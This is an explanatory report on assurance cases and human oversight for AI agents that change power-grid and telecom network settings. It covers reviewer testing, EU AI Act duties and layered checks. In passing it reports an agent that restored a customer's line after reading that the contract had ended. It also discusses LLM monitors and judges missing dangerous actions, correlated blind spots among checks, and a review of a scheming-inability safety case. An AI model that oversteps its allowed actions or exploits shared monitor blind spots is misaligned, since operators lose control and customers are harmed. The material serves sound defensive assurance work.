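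Avoiding failure earned 100 points. A failure with a well-timed alarm earned up to 100, or two thirds as much if the alarm named the wrong area. A failure without a valid alarm lost 200 points. These points made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before 5 of its 8 failures and the runner-up before 4 of its 8. In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, the best-timed alarm came 10 minutes ahead, which was just too late. In the seventh, it came 75 minutes ahead.

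The published scores imply that, even among the nine valid warnings, eight named the wrong area, which is worse than random guessing among the three areas would usually do. This calculation uses a penalty that grows with the square of the timing error, which reproduces all nine scores, unlike the linear formula printed in the paper. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

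They also found that a better controller can be harder to warn about. A simple rule sent an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with a controller that did nothing, but in only 10 when paired with one that took corrective action, because it raised alarms about problems the controller then solved. Adding a simulation of the next line failure raised these counts to 21 and 13.

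No person took part in these trials, so they don't show whether 35 minutes would have been enough to save the grid, or whether a real operator's attention recovers at a steady rate. The fixed budget also left the runner-up unable to send any alarm for 10% of the time, a flaw that a live network shouldn't copy. An operator can set a target for how often a network agent asks for help, but an agent that exceeds the target should stop taking on new work and still be able to call someone.

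### Control rooms after the competition

According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions became the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid operator. It leaves the choice to people, so its use there is not evidence that an agent can safely run a grid.

People usually decide how to reroute trains after a delay, with varying degrees of software support. The Swiss Federal Railways' system monitors traffic in real time and offers alternative routes, and Germany's railway has an automatic assistant for dispatchers. Newer approaches based on machine learning are mostly still limited to simulation.

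Air traffic control is the closest parallel to the approval load. Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that the main limit on airspace capacity is how much traffic controllers can monitor on the day. One response is to make decisions earlier. Planners can adjust flights and staffing up to seven days ahead, when people have plenty of time to review the software's recommendations.

Network operators can do the same with changes that aren't urgent. An engineer could review Monday's route filters on Thursday afternoon, instead of approving each one minutes before it goes live. The contract's readings expire after 10 minutes, so the gate would have to take new ones on Monday and cancel the approval if anything relevant had changed. The engineer's judgment of what the filters should do would still be useful, because it doesn't go out of date as quickly as a routing table.

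### What the EU's AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of this will become a legal duty. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
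- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every network change, so any of the three modes could comply if it gave people these abilities. An engineer with ten hours of reviews in an eight-hour shift could exercise little effective oversight, even with a stop button.

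Whether a network agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it is for. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission put its interpretation out for consultation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* summarizes it, a system can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm or its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that having a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class.

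On that reading, an agent that switches power lines is a strong candidate, even if an engineer approves every action. An agent that manages an office wireless network probably isn't. The route-filter agent is harder to classify because it could depend on whether the operator's network counts as critical and on what the customer uses the connection for. An operator can't settle the classification just by calling the agent an assistant.

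These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems was out, and it covers quality management. Operators that want to prepare therefore have the text of Article 14 but no finished European standard for meeting it.

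### What operators report and nobody has measured

Operators' accounts are cautious. Marton Sabli, who heads architecture for IT production at the Nordic operator Telia, says the company is "at the beginning of this journey" and has started with simple agents (Pearce, 2026, *Telia's path to building trust in multi-agent telecom networks*). TM Forum is urging operators that are moving AI into production to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*).

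Engineers who have tried such tools often like them. Nakamura (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave a chatbot to 105 engineers who were building and running a large demonstration network. The chatbot could search documents, read tickets and run commands on the equipment. Of the engineers' ratings, 68.1% were positive. These ratings are good evidence that the chatbot was helpful, but not that the engineers would notice its mistakes, since people can also be pleased with a wrong answer if they miss the error.

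Much less is known about how oversight changes over time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled, mostly artificial tasks. The experiments by Yan and by Dissanayake and colleagues each lasted one session, and neither tested network engineers. They can't show whether an engineer who has seen six months of good proposals still catches a bad one, how quickly engineers lose the skill of writing filters, or how well they take over from an agent in the middle of the night.

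An operator can start to answer these questions by testing its own staff. It can add known bad proposals to the review queue, such as a filter ending in "le 32", and have the software block them even if the reviewer approves them. Engineers should know that this happens, but not when. Adding two a week would produce 50 results in about six months. If reviewers caught 35 of the 50, their true rate would probably be between 55% and 82%, which is precise enough to show whether the 70% in the approval-load calculation was far too optimistic. Leyli-abadi and colleagues also suggest showing people patterns in their own decisions. A reviewer might learn, for example, that their last 50 approvals took 20 seconds each.

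Engineers also need scheduled practice. They could write one filter in ten by hand and regularly take over a failed rollout on the emulated network. This takes up some of the time the agent saves, but it keeps them able to do the work that will eventually return to them under the stop rules.

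## Making the assurance case and deciding how much autonomy to grant

Suppose the route-filter agent has worked for a year with an engineer approving every filter, and the operator is considering dropping that approval. The operator has trial results, gate records, restoration drills and figures on what its reviewers catch. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The operator can write one to find out whether its evidence supports letting the agent apply filters without approval.

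### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "at most 1 in 1,000 installed filters will be wrong". The evidence might be 3,000 trials without a failure. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, here because the trials were independent and resembled live requests. A defeater is a doubt that would invalidate the argument if it were correct. For example, every ticket in the trials may have been accurate, but some live tickets are wrong.

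Assurance 2.0 includes a search for doubts about the case, called defeaters, and aims for a case in which no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), these doubts can concern the evidence, whether the main claim is the right one, and how mature the theories behind the argument are.

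*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The argument did not define severe harm and left unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory.

The reviewers found counterexamples to the premise that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody hid anything in either incident, and the damage came from a single change that could affect a great deal of equipment or money.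 An assurance case for an agent that changes three routers at the edge of a network therefore provides little evidence that the same agent should be allowed to change the backbone.

### A case for the route filter

"The agent may change route filters on these three routers without prior approval" is a permission, so the operator first has to turn it into a claim that evidence could support or refute:

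*For the next 90 days, the agent can install `TO-PROVIDER` on A, B and C without prior approval, for a customer with one address block. At most 1 installed filter in 1,000 will be wrong, and a router that leaks a prefix will return to its saved configuration within 60 seconds.*

The numbers are illustrative, as before. Five smaller claims support this one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A defeater to answer |
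|---|---|---|
| The agent can change nothing else | The routers refuse every other write in a test | Another tool uses the same account |
| At most 1 installed filter in 1,000 is wrong | 3,000 independent trials without a failure; the gate rejects known bad filters every day | The customer register lists the wrong block |
| A leaking router is restored within 60 seconds | Timed drills on an emulated network | The monitor doesn't see the leak |
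| The agent reports success only when the service works | Readings from the routers, the provider and an outside machine | A collector cuts off long lists of routes |
| The permission lapses when its conditions change | Drills in which someone changes the model or stops the gate | The vendor changes the model without notice |

At about 1,000 filters a year, the second claim still allows roughly one wrong filter. Whoever grants the permission accepts that, so the case also needs the third claim. Restoring the router doesn't guarantee that the provider drops the leaked route within 60 seconds, so the main claim covers only what the operator controls.

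The year of approvals needs careful interpretation because the engineers were one of the checks. Suppose 1,000 proposals passed the gate and engineers rightly rejected two that would otherwise have gone live. If reviewers catch about 70% of bad proposals, two rejections suggest that about three were bad, which is three times the limit. The operator would miss this if it looked only at whether bad filters had reached the live network, so it should also log every proposal that passed the gate but was rejected by an engineer.

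The operator can answer a defeater by changing the system, collecting more evidence or narrowing the claim. For example, if a customer's entry in the register is wrong, every check would pass a filter for someone else's addresses, because they all compare the filter with that entry. The operator could add a comparison with the public registry that records who holds each address block, or limit the permission to customers whose entries a person has confirmed. If it does neither, the case should list the defeater as unresolved, where the person signing will see it.

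### Relying on the system around the model

Little of this case depends on how well the language model reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also developed Assurance 2.0, favor this approach in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They observe that as systems contain more machine learning, attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and they argue that the opposite is required.

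Their position belongs to what safety engineers call the dependability perspective, the tradition behind railway interlocks and aircraft controls. It requires engineers to understand almost completely how a critical system works, what its hazards are, and how the design removes or contains them. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so engineers in this tradition try to trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they do understand.

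This works best when a simple program can check the output. The verifier needs only the filter line and the routers' configurations and tables, not the agent's reasoning. Other checks, such as judging whether a ticket describes a real fault, need a learned model. Engineers can then add a second model built differently, but this helps only if the two models fail on different cases. Human review adds another layer, though it also misses some errors. An engineer is worse than the verifier at spotting "le 32", but may notice that the request itself makes no sense.

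One objection is that many tasks have no simple checker. No program can confirm why a customer is offline the way a verifier can confirm what a filter permits. Later work partly supports this objection. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examined 456 recorded runs in which agents handled telecom customers' problems in a benchmark. The benchmark's own scoring failed 231 of them. Adding a rule checker, a check on whether facts supported the agent's actions, and an early-warning monitor raised the number of flagged runs to 407. In one run that the benchmark scored as a success, the agent read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway. Huang does not count the 49 unflagged runs as compliant, because the checks may have missed something.

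A gate could have enforced that one prohibition exactly if every relevant call had gone through it. But as Huang points out, a gate can't enforce "perform a diagnostic after every repair", because it can only refuse actions, not make them happen.

A simple checker also covers only the cases its developers anticipated. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 pattern-matching rules on dangerous agent actions. The rules missed about 6% of these actions in two collections that developers had used to tune or patch the rules, and 53% in a third that covered cloud services and infrastructure. A language-model checker covers more cases but gives a weaker guarantee. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that some published guarantees for data systems limit only how far the output departs from a language model's answer, which may be wrong.

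The reply is right about whole tasks, but an operator can often split a task. The agent can investigate why the customer is offline without any checker, as long as the change it proposes has to pass one. A wrong diagnosis then mostly wastes time. This fits the view of Zhang and colleagues, who want a system's permission to execute to stay aligned with what it can infer and verify. Splitting works less well if delay does serious harm, or if a change can satisfy every invariant and still hurt customers, as when an agent moves traffic onto equipment with a hidden fault. Those changes should still require an engineer's approval for now.

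### Why the checks do not multiply

Assurance cases that rely on several layers of checks often miscalculate the combined miss rate. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. But if some bad changes are hard for all three checks to detect, the second and third might each miss half of what got past the earlier ones. Together they would then miss 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%.

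| Of 1,000 bad changes | Independent checks | Overlapping checks |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the first | 100 | 100 |
| Get past the second | 10 | 50 |
| Get past the third | 1 | 25 |

The overlapping checks miss 2.5% of wrong drafts, 25 times as many as the independent checks, although each check can still miss 10% when tested alone. This difference can determine whether the agent gets its permission. If 5% of its drafts are wrong and the checks accept every right one, the independent checks let through about 1 wrong filter per 19,000 installed. The overlapping checks let through about 1 per 760, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000.

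Yang measured this effect on 560 dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. Two language models used as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When the pattern-matching rules were paired with one of those judges, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected with independent errors.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

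n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent check. The three overlapping checks in the table are worth 1.6. When Yang counted referral to a person as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 checks, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

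These results support combining a rule-based check with a model, but they don't prove that the two fail independently. Yang's formal tests could not establish independence even with 560 cases. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks, so the results don't show how well the checks would work against an attacker who looks for a case that all of them miss.

Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which deals with AI agents in software development, gives a simple formula for this. Let p be each check's miss rate, K the number of checks, and s the share of cases in which all the checks either catch the fault together or miss it together. The joint miss rate is

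s × p + (1 − s) × p^K

With p at 10% and three checks, an s of 24% is enough to produce the 2.5% in the table. Adding checks shrinks only the second term, so even a hundred checks would miss 2.4%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reaches a similar result with the beta factor, reliability engineers' term for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause.

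Buying the second checker from another company doesn't ensure that it will make different errors from the first. Yang found no clear advantage for judges from different vendors once the comparison was limited to well-documented results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they have the same developer or architecture, but also when both are highly accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise treats differences in provider and architecture as weak evidence of independence.

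Reading the models' internal states doesn't help much either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares the answers of 15 open models with readings of their internal states. When the readings were used, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. This was because the readings were more accurate, since their errors overlapped at least as much as those in the answers.

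### Looking for shared causes

An operator can start by listing everything that two or more checks depend on, then deliberately breaking each item in a test.

| Shared item | How one error could pass several checks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The agent and its reviewer both misread "le 32" | Give the reviewer the agent's own confirmed errors |
| Data | The agent and the gate use the same wrong register entry | Put a wrong entry in a test copy |
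| Invariants | The gate and the rollout monitor both lack a rule | Have another engineer write the rules separately and compare |
| Telemetry | The gate and the monitor both read A through a collector that drops the /25s | Hide the /25s from the collector and see whether another check finds them |
| Test cases | The team tunes the agent and scores the gate on the same examples | Score both on another team's cases |
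| Server | The gate and the restoration software run on one machine | Switch it off during a trial rollout |

Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend a similar inventory of models, training data, tools, guardrails and hosting, and would not treat a checker as independent if its components are unknown. They also ask who controls the checker and who could alter its evidence. They grade components, control and evidence from 0 to 3 each, and use the lowest as the overall grade. An outside auditor therefore gets a low grade if it relies on the same model as the agent, or on logs that the agent could edit.

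Shared test data is easy to overlook because the agreement it produces looks like independent confirmation. In Huang's telecom runs, the early-warning monitor and the benchmark's scoring flagged 161 of the same runs, compared with 93 expected by chance. The monitor had learned from the benchmark's labels, so Huang counts the two as one source of evidence. If the labels are wrong, both will be wrong. This risk is real, since *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* reports that experts found labeling errors in 52.8% of one widely used set of database questions.

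An inventory shows where checks could fail together, but not how often they do. To measure how often, the operator has to run every check on the same bad drafts and record all the verdicts. Logs from a live gate usually aren't enough, because the gate stops at the first rejection and the later checks never run on that draft. If the checks are tested on 120 independent bad drafts and each draft is caught by at least one check, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the checks together miss less than 2.5% of bad drafts. Supporting the 0.1% figure would take 3,000 drafts, again with none missed by every check.

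The operator should also judge a new check by what it catches that the others miss. Yang added rules for cloud services to the pattern-matching layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly recommends that AI safety research put effort into techniques that are unlikely to fail when the leading ones do.

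Human reviewers need the same test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) says that a human reviewer's independence from a machine should be measured, and that the way a team organizes its reviews can easily destroy that independence. People tend to treat a passed check as the end of the work, so the operator could have the engineer write down which prefixes the provider should receive before seeing the computed result.

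Checks will always overlap somewhat in what they miss. In an experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so even checks with nothing in common can miss the same change.

### Raising and lowering autonomy

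An operator should decide how much autonomy to grant for one class of change at a time. These rules for the route filter are an example, and a class of change that could do more harm would need stricter ones.

| The agent may | Evidence needed to reach this step | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose filters | Good results on replayed changes | Repeated false or missing evidence in its proposals |
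| Install after approval | 300 clean independent trials; timed restorations succeed; the gate rejects every known bad filter | A write outside its scope, or a failed restoration |
| Install without prior approval | 3,000 clean trials; a joint test of all checks; no justified rejection by an engineer in the last 300 proposals that passed the gate; an answer to every defeater | Any leak; the gate accepts a known bad filter; an unexpected model version; missing records |

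Raising autonomy should require evidence and signatures, but any one of the listed events or one engineer on duty should be enough to lower it. The requirements differ because lowering autonomy by mistake takes up an hour of engineers' time a week, to review 20 filters at three minutes each, while leaving it too high can cause customers to lose their connections. When autonomy drops, the agent should start no new installations, and the rollout software should complete or reverse any that are under way.

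One wrong filter doesn't disprove a claim that allows 1 in 1,000 changes to be wrong. If the true rate is exactly that, there is a 26% chance of two or more wrong filters in a year of 1,000 changes. The operator should still go back to approving changes until someone has explained the failure, since approvals take only an hour a week and the failure may not have been bad luck.

Autonomy saves little time when there are few filters to approve. With 20 filters a week, dropping approval saves an hour of work a week and some waiting, but the operator must accept about one wrong filter a year. Many operators would sensibly keep the approval. With 2,000 filters a week, the argument for autonomy is much stronger, because approval would take 100 hours a week and tired reviewers might catch few errors.

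The person responsible for the service on A, B and C should sign the decision, because that person can accept the risk on the operator's behalf. Someone outside the agent's team should also sign to confirm they have looked for defeaters. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that developers who write their own cases are subject to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. A vendor can supply evidence, but shouldn't decide whether it is sufficient. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. A review of a day or two may be enough for three routers, but not for the backbone.

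### What reopens the case

Traditional assurance cases assume that the system is fairly stable, the evidence is stable and people manage changes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that autonomous AI systems challenge all three assumptions, and that assurance cases for these systems should track delegated authority, changed assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that invalidate the argument. Huang's assessment covers the whole deployment: the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment.

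A change to one part doesn't always require the operator to start again.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or documents for the agent | Clean trials; joint test of the checks | Router permissions; restoration times |
| New model for the reviewer | Joint test of the checks | The agent's error rate before review |
| New tool or wider permission | Scope tests and clean trials; review of hazards | Accuracy of the verifier |
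| New router software | Accuracy of the verifier; permissions; restoration times | How well the agent reads tickets |
| Second address block or second provider | The main claim, since it covers neither | Results for customers within the old limits |

The operator also has to notice when the model changes. Yang requested one model by a general name, and the service used a different version for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only a field recorded with each call showed the difference. An operator should therefore log the version that answers each call, and have software require approval for the agent's actions again when that version differs from the one in the assurance case.

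Such changes can have large effects. In Yang's test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. But Sonnet 4.6 also blocked 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. An operator that upgraded its reviewer from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 might welcome the drop in false alarms without noticing that the reviewer now missed more than four times as many dangerous actions.

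Huang's ledger is a simple way to keep the case up to date. It lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Each entry in the route-filter case could include the model version, router software and date behind its evidence. If one of these changed, the entry would automatically move from "established" to "addressed but not established", and the agent would need approval again until someone renewed the evidence.

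### Frameworks on offer in 2026

Confidence in AI agents seems to exceed the evidence for them. TM Forum's chief executive said in a 2026 keynote that 72% of enterprises claim high trust in how their AI agents function, while 18% can offer evidence fit for a regulator (Developing Telecoms, *TM Forum*, 2026). The report doesn't name the survey behind these figures, which cover enterprises in general, so they are only a rough guide to telecom operators.

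*Concepts and Principles of Trust for Autonomous Networks including IMT-2020 and Beyond* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm (ITU-T), comes closest to linking evidence with the authority a network is given. It recommends evaluating an autonomous network in a digital twin or similar simulation, expressing the result as a percentage, and repeating the evaluation periodically. The operator then chooses one of six verdicts. "Fully trust" allows use everywhere until the next evaluation, "tend to trust" allows it in a few scenarios at specific times, and "fully distrust" means the supplier must rebuild the system.

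ITU-T gives no metrics or thresholds, though, and tells operators to weigh "subjective factors" as well, so two operators could see the same percentage and reach opposite verdicts. ITU-T also describes the text as technical information, not a binding specification, and its scope has not changed since November 2021, before today's language-model agents existed.

TM Forum's recent work concentrates on individual actions. Its proof of concept *Zero-trust agents for Autonomous Networks* covers the agent's identity, the policy that limits it, observation of its behavior, and evidence for critical actions. This would answer much of Pearce's question about proving what an agent did and whether it stayed within its limits. Such evidence doesn't show that the action was right, since an approved agent could install the "le 32" filter and leave a perfect record. The governance documents that would set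 out the approach are still proposals. TM Forum says the project aims to bring agents into governed production within hours. Hours may be enough to set up identities and permissions, but not to run the route-filter agent's 3,000 trials on one emulator.

Another TM Forum project, *Building trust in ANL4*, draws on a deployment by the operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The operator reports 20% faster fault repair, 20% fewer major incidents and a 30% more efficient operations center. Like China Mobile's figures, these don't include the rate of wrong changes, which is the figure an assurance case needs most.

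The NGMN Alliance argues that commercial adoption will depend more on interoperability and supporting systems than on the capability of individual models. Its examples of supporting systems include auditable execution, validation in a digital twin and assurance throughout an agent's life. It offers this as informational guidance and warns readers not to design products from it.

Two frameworks from outside the telecom industry address the independence of people who check AI. As Ghanem and Al-Bander describe it, the UK government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI calls for testing by people outside the project team and for logs that make a system auditable, but doesn't specify how independent the testers must be or how much a log proves. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to be impartial. This requirement covers who controls the auditor, but not whether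 the auditor's software uses the same model as the agent being audited.

| Framework | Status | Evidence it calls for | What the operator must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T trust principles | Not binding | Repeated evaluation in a twin or simulation | What to measure and what score is enough |
| TM Forum zero-trust project | Proof of concept | A policy check for every action and a record of critical ones | How many wrong actions are acceptable |
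| NGMN Alliance report | Guidance | None that is binding; it lists needed capabilities | How to test them |
| UK public-sector toolkit | Guidance | Tests by outsiders to the project; logs | How independent the testers must be |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Standard for certification bodies | Impartiality of the certifier | Whether the auditor and the agent share components |

Unlike these frameworks, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. For the route filter, an operator could take the evaluation cycle from ITU-T and the action records from TM Forum. The operator would still have to set the limit of 1 wrong filter in 1,000, the number of trials, and the events after which the agent would need approval again.
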